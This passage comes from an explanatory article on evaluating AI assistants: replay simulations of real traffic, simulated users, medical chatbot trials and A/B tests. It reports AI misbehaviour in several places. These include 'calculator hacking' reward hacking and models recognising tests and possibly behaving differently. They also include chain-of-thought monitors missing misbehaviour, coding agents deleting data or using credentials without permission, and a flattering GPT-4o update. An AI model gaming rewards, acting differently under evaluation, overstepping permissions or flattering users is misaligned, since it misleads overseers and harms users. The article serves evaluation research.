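and lower is better. They took the difference between the two methods' scores in each category and averaged it over the 20 categories. Then they recalculated the average with every possible combination of plus and minus signs on the 20 differences, about a million in all. If the simulation were no better than the rival forecast, the true average should look ordinary among these. Against the forecast that nothing changes, it did: the simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with p = 0.66.

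This doesn't show that the two forecasts are equally good, because the score gives common failures much more weight. Being off by a factor of 2.5 on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's score more than being off by a factor of 21 on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. The measurement of fabricated facts also looks the least reliable. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its grader for this category is less precise than the others, and the GPT-5.5 card suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false flags.

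The simulation did better than the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers say this result isn't confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage because the team converted their scores into rates by fitting a line for each category through just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts on non-violent crime, so the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

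Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Before a release, nobody knows which categories will change, so a decision-maker can only consider how often the simulation is right when it predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and five of those had the right direction.

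One of the three misses suggests an easy improvement, which is to compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate instead of its real one. For harassment, the forecast of 36.5 was well below GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0, implying a fall, but the real rate rose to 63.4. A simulation of GPT-5.2 had also come out too low, at 37.6, so comparing the two simulations would have predicted almost no change, which is close to what happened. Errors that affect both simulations equally cancel out in this comparison, and OpenAI has since adopted it for its system cards.

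### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do whatever scores well in training instead of what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, but it tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

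A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because the old conversations differ from the new ones. To separate these, Williams and colleagues ran one more simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own real conversations. Let $F$ be the forecast rate (GPT-5.4 replying in GPT-5.2's conversations), $S$ the rate in the extra simulation, and $R$ the real rate. Then

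$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

$F$ and $S$ come from the same model in the same simulated environment, so $F/S$ isolates the effect of the older conversations. In $S/R$, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, and only the environment differs.

Suppose the shop forecasts 12 failures per 1,000 replies, the extra simulation gives 10, and the real rate is 20. The older conversations made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.2, and the environment made it too low by a factor of 2. These errors partly cancel, leaving the forecast too low by a factor of about 1.7. If two large errors cancelled fully, the overall forecast could be accurate despite both of them.

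For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their reply-generating software and the live version, which they have since fixed. That is plausible for calculator hacking, which depends on how a tool behaves, but the study doesn't include a new forecast of it with the corrected software.

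Using older conversations had a smaller effect, though perhaps a larger one than necessary. The team sampled GPT-5.2 conversations from a window that ended on January 31, 2026, and measured GPT-5.4's real failure rates from March 12 onward. In the typical category, failure rates varied more over the weeks of a single release than between one release and the next. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, so user behaviour isn't the only possible cause. Either way, it makes sense to use the most recent conversations available.

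### Finding failures that aren't on the list

Williams and colleagues say the automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. That is one success, identified in hindsight, and it involved a fairly common failure.

They also audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that any new kind occurred in at most about 3 of every 100,000 replies. They assume that the audit always detects a new failure that appears at least 10 times in the sample. A failure with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, and the chance of seeing fewer than 10 is 0.5%. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds of failure brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but one rediscovered failure is weak evidence that the audit detects every failure that appears at least ten times.

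### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Models often recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. It can also look less safe than it is if it acts carelessly because it believes that nothing in a toy environment is real. In both cases, the test doesn't predict how the model behaves in real use, however many tasks and runs it includes.

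Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each finished conversation and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. Monitors searched the chain of thought for statements that the conversation was a test of the model's alignment and, separately, for any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model ("metagaming").

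| Source of the conversations | Judged to be an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

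Tests for scheming check whether a model will deceive people or secretly work against them. The detector correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations from each ordinary test in the study. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it misclassified a real conversation as a test, the user was usually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with homework.

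The first column measures whether a model can identify a test when asked, not whether it thinks about being tested while it works. On AIME, the detector was right nearly every time, but the model's reasoning almost never mentioned oversight. The 26.8% for scheming tests also comes almost entirely from one test, about sabotaging safety research, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples. The model mentioned being evaluated in 44% of samples on that test, compared with less than 5% on most of the others.

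None of this affects the main finding, that simulated conversations look about as natural to the model as real ones. This is to be expected, since everything except the last reply is real. Their naturalness is a considerable advantage over tests that people write from scratch, and the advantage grows as models get better at noticing tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. OpenAI reports that Apollo therefore considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests weak evidence about its alignment.

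### Coding agents and imitation tools

Replaying a chat takes only text, but a coding agent reads files, runs commands and sends network requests, and can do so hundreds of times in a single job. The files and services have usually changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the damage that the evaluation is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore has a second language model play the part of the tools. The agent issues a command, and the simulator writes the response that the real tool would probably have given. It gets four kinds of help:

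- The original conversation. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same result, including any errors and lost connections. Those matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations.
- Read-only access to some network services.

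Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 couldn't tell the endings apart.

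If a judge can't tell a simulated ending from the real one, that result applies only to that judge and its instructions. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated ending won 42% of the time in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% in its test of GPT-6 Astra. A more direct check is to simulate a released model and compare the simulated failure rates with the real ones. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, it said the rates of misbehaviour matched "just about, within error bars".

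### A public substitute

Only the company that runs a chatbot has its conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to see how well outsiders could do it. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new last reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

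The WildChat simulation's estimates differed from real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The simulation correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the honesty categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

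An outside auditor could use these forecasts to notice that one kind of failure is ten times as common as another, but using them to rank companies would be risky. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, and the study checked the forecasts only against OpenAI's own traffic. Another company's users may ask for different things, and only that company could measure how far off the forecasts are.

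### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has included such forecasts in its system cards since GPT-5.4. In the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026, it called the method experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The forecast for harassment was 56 per 100,000 replies.

For the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI forecast GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior by simulating both Sol and GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's conversations and comparing the two. Only two kinds of disallowed content showed statistically significant changes. Sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses to users with delusional or manic beliefs fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the honesty categories, concealed uncertainty fell by 10% and false claims of finished work by about 30%. OpenAI used a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories. If it still tracked about 20 categories, chance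 alone could produce up to two significant results.

This forecast differs from the same model's results on the hard prompts. On those prompts, the model's score dropped markedly for gore and didn't really change for sexual content. In the simulation, sexual content got worse and gore wasn't among the significant changes. Both results can be right, because a model can get worse at difficult requests for gore that hardly anyone makes. Someone deciding what to fix first would want to know which result better matched the complaints after launch.

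OpenAI also gives a median simulation error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for the honesty categories. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 in its own conversations, so they measure only the error from the environment ($S/R$ above), not how well the method predicts a new model. Part of the error is also noise. If the simulated and real samples each contain 20 flags, even a perfect simulation will give rates that differ by a factor of up to about 1.7 in 90% of cases. OpenAI found that noise could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but that several errors for the honesty categories were too large for noise to explain.

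The card doesn't compare April's forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened. OpenAI says it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison, and that it will prioritize such checks in future cards. April's forecast for harassment by GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000. The new forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, which was not significantly different from the new simulation of GPT-5.5, so most of the sixfold fall must come from the change in measurement. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old graders and software running until the real data arrive, as Williams and colleagues did for GPT-5.4.

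For coding agents, the simulation's predictions have been roughly checked against real use. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data or using credentials without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI's staff started using the model, monitoring showed increases of a similar size, though OpenAI doesn't give the two figures side by side.

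In September 2026, the simulation for GPT-6 Astra again covered coding agents inside OpenAI. On 54,218 past tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's endings for seriously unwanted actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few flags, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. On a similar set, GPT-6 Sol had 42 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 66. However, Astra got more flags than its predecessor for searching for credentials. OpenAI presents these results as a comparison between models and doesn't compare them with the rates it observed once staff were using Astra.

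The improvement is harder to interpret because, according to the Astra card, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Either Astra is more suspicious in general or it noticed something artificial about the simulation. Comparison with the original sessions can't show which, because they came from a mix of other models. Leaving out all tasks where either model expressed this suspicion gave almost the same result (57% fewer flags instead of 53%). That is somewhat reassuring, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

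The monitor also relies on the chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. Some flags could therefore be missing because the monitor no longer detects the misbehaviour. This is more of a worry for subtle deception than for highly destructive actions, which can usually be detected without the reasoning.

### What a replay can't measure

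The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so the two rates can both be wrong even when they agree closely. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 adds 10 false flags per 100,000 replies, and half of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4 each had fewer than 20 flags per 100,000.

Agreement between forecast and reality is also weak evidence about conversations that are missing from both. OpenAI uses only chats from people who allow it to train on their data. It leaves out temporary chats, chats with attached files, and conversations from business customers and from developers who use its models in their own products. People may well choose temporary chats for private questions, so the failure rates there could be quite different.

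OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure harms that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Importance sampling could help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with failures that arise only when a new ability leads people to make requests they never made before.

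Finally, the new model writes only one reply, at the end of a conversation that an older model helped shape. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates of how often replies break its rules. For the shop, the later turns matter more. Suppose the new assistant asks for an order number where the old one guessed. The shop can use the replay to judge whether the question was polite and sensible, but it can't find out whether the customer would have answered or given up, because the customer never saw the question.

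## Trials with people and with simulated users

To learn how a customer would respond to the new assistant, the shop can pay people to act as customers or have a second language model play the part. The best evidence on how much this choice matters comes from medicine, where a team led from Oxford tested the same chatbots alone, with people and with simulated patients.

### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed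 the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The scenarios included irrelevant details, as a real patient's account would.

The team randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four arms. People in three arms chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person worked through up to two scenarios, until every arm had 600 responses. They chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list.

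When the team gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. Participants in all four arms tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

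The significance tests treat the 600 responses in each arm as independent, although most people gave two and all the responses came from the same ten scenarios. This can't explain gaps this large. But ten scenarios are a small sample of the medical problems people have, so the result is much more certain for these ten than for health questions in general.

### Where the answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned:

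| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Roughly 26 points disappeared because the models didn't get the whole story or misread it. At least another 31 points disappeared after a model had named a relevant condition, because the person didn't include it in the final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. People listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. (The scoring rule also favours longer lists, so part of the gap between models and people may come from how many conditions each of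 them named.)

The team read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out important information, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Some people asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could answer. The models also made mistakes. One recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

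In the most alarming case, two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat the difference as sensitivity to wording, but it could equally be ordinary variation between runs. One reply to each message isn't enough to tell which.

### Exam questions as a predictor

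Developers often support medical claims with MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked the 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their scenarios. For each scenario, they compared the models' scores on these questions with the scores of people who used the models in that scenario. The models' exam scores were higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20%.

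The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the human results, but some scenarios had too few matching questions for this to be strong evidence. Tinnitus had only six, which gives a standard error of up to 20 points, enough to hide a moderate correlation. The trial also tested only three models, too few to show whether models that score higher on the exam tend to get better results with users. It does show that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results with users.

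### Newer models and later trials

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, when all three models were old. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

Tests without users suggest that newer models still make serious mistakes on their own:

- *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* ran 16 ChatGPT models ten times each on 45 cases. The best reached 78% accuracy, and newer models were not better overall.
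- *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The test was designed to find weak points, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use.
- *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate and the most consistent between runs, but like the other two it sometimes underestimated urgent cases.

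The largest later trial, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem of information not reaching the model. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one. The two that used a doctor's standard questions had the right diagnosis among their top five 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

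Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to incomplete or distorted information from users. The table above doesn't support this, because the larger loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. An interview can't repair that loss. *SymptomAI* measured only whether the chatbot's list was right, not what users concluded from it. The study is good evidence that chatbots should ask more questions, but whether people then make better decisions is still unknown. Its accuracy figures also depend on only the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

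*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents designed to prepare them for a doctor's visit. Users of the agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask than users of the plain chatbot. In a study of 98 clinic patients, described in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a stop in up to 3% of chats. The study also had no comparison group.

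A closer successor to the Oxford trial is a randomised trial in China, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It also uses written scenarios, and compares a chatbot with a conventional internet search as an aid to self-diagnosis. The registration lists the trial as completed, but the results have not yet appeared.

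### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a language model with instructions to play a person. For the shop, a test conversation would go like this:

1. The shop writes a goal ("get the second payment refunded"), the facts that the customer knows (name, order number, dates) and a persona ("impatient, writes short messages, not used to chatbots").
2. The simulator reads these and writes the customer's first message. It doesn't see the assistant's instructions or the shop's database.
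3. The assistant replies, looking things up as it would in the real product. The simulator reads the reply and writes the next message.
4. The conversation ends when the simulator signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on the number of messages.
5. A grader checks the result. In τ-bench, a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

The simulator adds a second source of variation. It might give the order number at once in one run and only when asked in another, and the assistant may succeed in the first run and fail in the second. This variation is part of the within-task variance, so averaging over more runs reduces its effect.

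The choice of simulator also shifts the whole score, and repeating runs doesn't help with that. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested one agent, GPT-4o, on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with four different models as the customer. Its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a score is meant to hold for any reasonable simulator, its variance is

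$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\tau^2 + w/N}{M} + \sigma_u^2$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the true scores between simulators. In these data it is about 4 points, with a large uncertainty because there are only four simulators. A team that uses one simulator can run it a thousand times and still be off by that much. Even agreement between several simulators wouldn't prove much about people, since they could all be wrong in the same direction.

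### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, must not invent symptoms and should use simple language. It went through each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the human results. Telling a model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge, which probably explains part of the difference.

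The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right action or none did, so ten runs of this simulator are closer to repeated answers from one patient than to answers from ten different patients.

Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people when the task was choosing a course of action, and there was no visible relationship when the task was naming conditions. Each comparison used ten scenarios, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected, but a strong one is unlikely.

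### Customers from four countries

Seshadri and colleagues then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one group of 22. Each person received instructions for four shopping tasks, such as returning an item, and chatted with the GPT-4o agent. The tasks came from a set of 18, which the researchers chose based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five attempts at each task with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

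They measured the error of the simulation as

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate on tasks of difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. ECE stands for expected calibration error. An ECE of 15 means that the simulated success rate is off by 15 percentage points at a typical level, in either direction.

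| Group | Agent's success rate | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

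The average with simulated customers is 50% because of how the researchers chose the tasks. That is close to the result for speakers of Standard American English of all ages (50.6%), but about 11 points higher than the result for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). The gap between the dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was largest among people over 55, although that comparison includes the group of 22. The differences between countries were not significant.

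The study recruited white speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so dialect may not be the whole cause. Still, a shop that relied on the simulation would have had no sign that one group of customers was getting worse service.

The ECE figures are too high. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing all five runs, which would give it a simulated success rate of 0%. Running the same simulator again would produce some successes on such tasks, so part of the measured error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. Chance also raises the figures, since even a perfect simulator would have an ECE of about 5 in a group of 40. Both problems affect the groups of 40 about equally, so the comparison between dialects is more trustworthy than any single figure, but the smaller differences between countries mean little.

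### Thirty-one simulators against 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. They had three separate groups of people, 451 in total, go through every task once, and did the same with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

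Their conversations suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. It was also polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Simulators tended to provide all the details up front and to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might complain. With four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users, success rates were lower than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to realism.

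An index from 0 to 100 combined six measures of how closely simulated users resembled people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people, when compared with the other people, scored 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better simulators, as Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher than GPT-5.

The components matter more than the total for anyone who needs only a success rate. When GPT-4o played the customer, its writing was very unlike a person's (it scored 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 between groups of people). But its ECE was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people, so it predicted fairly well how often the agent succeeded at each level of difficulty.

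Simulators are worse at replacing people's opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than people did, and its answers showed more willingness to use the agent again. The program that grades τ-bench is no substitute for people's opinions either. People considered the task done in 71% of the conversations that the program failed and about 67% of those that it passed. Some of this disagreement comes from errors in τ-bench's answer keys. In other cases the customer can't know that the database is wrong, so a shop needs both the program's grade and the customer's opinion.

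Better instructions might make simulators more realistic, but the evidence is mixed. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a persona based on their findings, and its ECE rose from 18 to 29 points on 50 tasks.

### People who act a part

All three comparisons use people as the standard, but those people were playing roles. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and judged that the user alone had caused 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some participants had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. A real customer with two items to return is unlikely to forget the second, as a participant working from instructions might. The success rates measured with people may therefore be too low,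 and simulators may overestimate success by less than the comparisons suggest.

Acting can also make the task easier. The Oxford participants read a clear description of their symptoms, while a real patient has to notice symptoms and put them into words, possibly while in pain or afraid. The participants received £2.25 each and lost nothing by being wrong. Low effort could have lowered all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why the control group, which was paid the same, did better at naming conditions.

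*SymptomAI* recruited people with real symptoms, so participants didn't have to act out a scenario, but the researchers usually didn't know the right answer, which is always known in a trial with scenarios. It makes sense to start with scenarios and move to real patients under supervision once a system does well, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

### When a simulator is good enough

The clearest advantage of simulated users is scale. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) tested one part of its system on 37,200 simulated cases, whereas the Oxford trial collected 2,400 responses in eight weeks. The Oxford participants' fees came to about £2,900, not counting platform fees or the doctors' and researchers' time. The delay can be a bigger obstacle than the money, because a developer who changes a prompt every day can't wait eight weeks for each result.

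A simulator can also play the same customer repeatedly, and it can describe a heart attack or suicidal thoughts without putting anyone at risk. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) paired 60 invented personas with 30 descriptions of symptoms in Japanese, including emergencies. Reducing the randomness of the model's output made its advice more repeatable, but the model still underestimated some emergencies. A failure like this is worth fixing even if no real patient would use those exact words.

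Simulators are therefore well suited to finding failures but less reliable for showing that failures are rare, because a cooperative simulated customer never triggers the failures that an impatient or confused customer would.

### Calibrating a simulator with a small human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and level of difficulty. The human conversations should be split into two sets, one for improving the simulator and one for checking it. The people should also resemble the product's users, since a simulator that matches speakers of one dialect may not match speakers of another.

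The shop can then use the human results to correct the simulated score. Suppose it has $M$ tasks, runs the simulator on all of them, and has people do a random $n$ of them. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar s_M - \bar s_n)$$

Here $\bar h_n$ is the success rate with people, $\bar s_n$ is the simulated rate on the same $n$ tasks, and $\bar s_M$ is the simulated rate on all tasks. The factor $\lambda$ is the slope of a regression of the human results on the simulated ones, and it is zero if the simulator doesn't predict which tasks people find hard.

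Suppose the simulated success rate is 78% on 1,000 tasks and 76% on the 100 that people also did. People succeeded on 64% of those 100. The simulated rate is 12 points too high on the shared tasks, and the 2-point gap between the simulated rates suggests that those tasks were slightly harder than average. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate is 64% + 0.5 × (78% − 76%), or 65%.

How much precision the simulator adds depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the human and simulated results across tasks:

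$$SE = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{1-\rho^2\Big(1-\frac{n}{M}\Big)}$$

where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of single human results, here 0.48. The 100 human conversations alone give a standard error of 4.8 points. A correlation of 0.3 lowers it to 4.6, and one of 0.6 lowers it to 3.9, which is as good as about 50 extra human conversations. Much higher correlations are rare, because people's results on the same task vary too. With an intraclass correlation of 0.375, as in the shop's original pool of messages, even a perfect simulator couldn't exceed 0.61. For naming medical conditions, where the Oxford team found no relationship, 900 more simulated tasks would have added almost nothing.

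Most developers want to compare two versions, though, and a simulator that overestimates both by 12 points still gives the right difference between them. Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues had people test more than one agent, so we can't tell from their results whether simulators rank agents correctly. A new version could easily gain more with simulated customers than with real ones, for example by handling long, complete messages better. The shop can check this by having people try both versions on the same 100 tasks. With a paired standard error of about 5.6 points, this test won't confirm a 5-point improvement, but it should reveal whether a 20-point gain in the simulator is absent with people.

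## Live A/B experiments compared with offline scores

People who act as customers have nothing at stake, and someone else has chosen their problem. The shop can avoid both limitations by running an A/B experiment, in which it gives the new assistant to a randomly chosen group of its real customers and compares them with the rest.

### How an A/B experiment works

1. The shop picks an outcome metric that the new version should improve, such as the share of customers whose problem it solves without a human colleague. It also picks guardrail metrics that must not get worse, such as complaints, waiting time and cost.
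2. A program assigns each customer at random to the old version (the control) or the new one (the treatment). Customers keep their version throughout.
3. Both versions run at the same time, preferably for whole weeks, because Monday's messages differ from Saturday's.
4. The shop checks the size of the groups. If it planned equal halves and gets 5,200 and 4,800 customers, the assignment or the logging is almost certainly broken.
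5. It compares the metrics.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version they use, including things nobody measured. Comparing this month's customers with last month's doesn't ensure this.

The analysis should use one number per customer, because one customer's conversations form a cluster and are not independent, like test questions about the same text. If every customer has ten conversations and the results of any two of them correlate at 0.2, the true standard error is 1.7 times what a formula for independent conversations gives. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) accounts for this by resampling whole users when it calculates significance.

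Live experiments need a lot of traffic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of problems solved from 80% to 82%, the shop needs about 6,000 customers in each group. At 10,000 messages a month, that takes more than a month even if every message comes from a different customer. A shop with several ideas a week can't test them all this way, so it wants to know whether its offline scores predict the live results.

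### What acceptances, return visits and ratings measure

Live metrics record what users do, which is only an indirect sign of output quality. A developer can accept a suggested line of code and delete it a minute later. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports an A/B test of a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini in which developers accepted 4.5% more of the suggested code, but the survival rate of accepted code in the final submissions rose by 16.8%. The acceptance rate can also rise because a tool makes fewer suggestions. The filter in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* held back weak suggestions, which raised the acceptance rate but lowered the share of code that the tool completed.

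Return visits are just as ambiguous. A user who comes back within six hours may do so because the answer helped or because it didn't, as Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) note in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, a study of a conversational assistant at Meta.

Ratings measure how people feel about the answer, and a company can raise them without improving the assistant. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that an assistant gets better ratings if it hands hard cases and frustrated customers to human staff. They therefore also track how many customers it helps without a handover. Users may also like an answer that is bad for them. For example, a GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests, but OpenAI later withdrew it because it flattered people.

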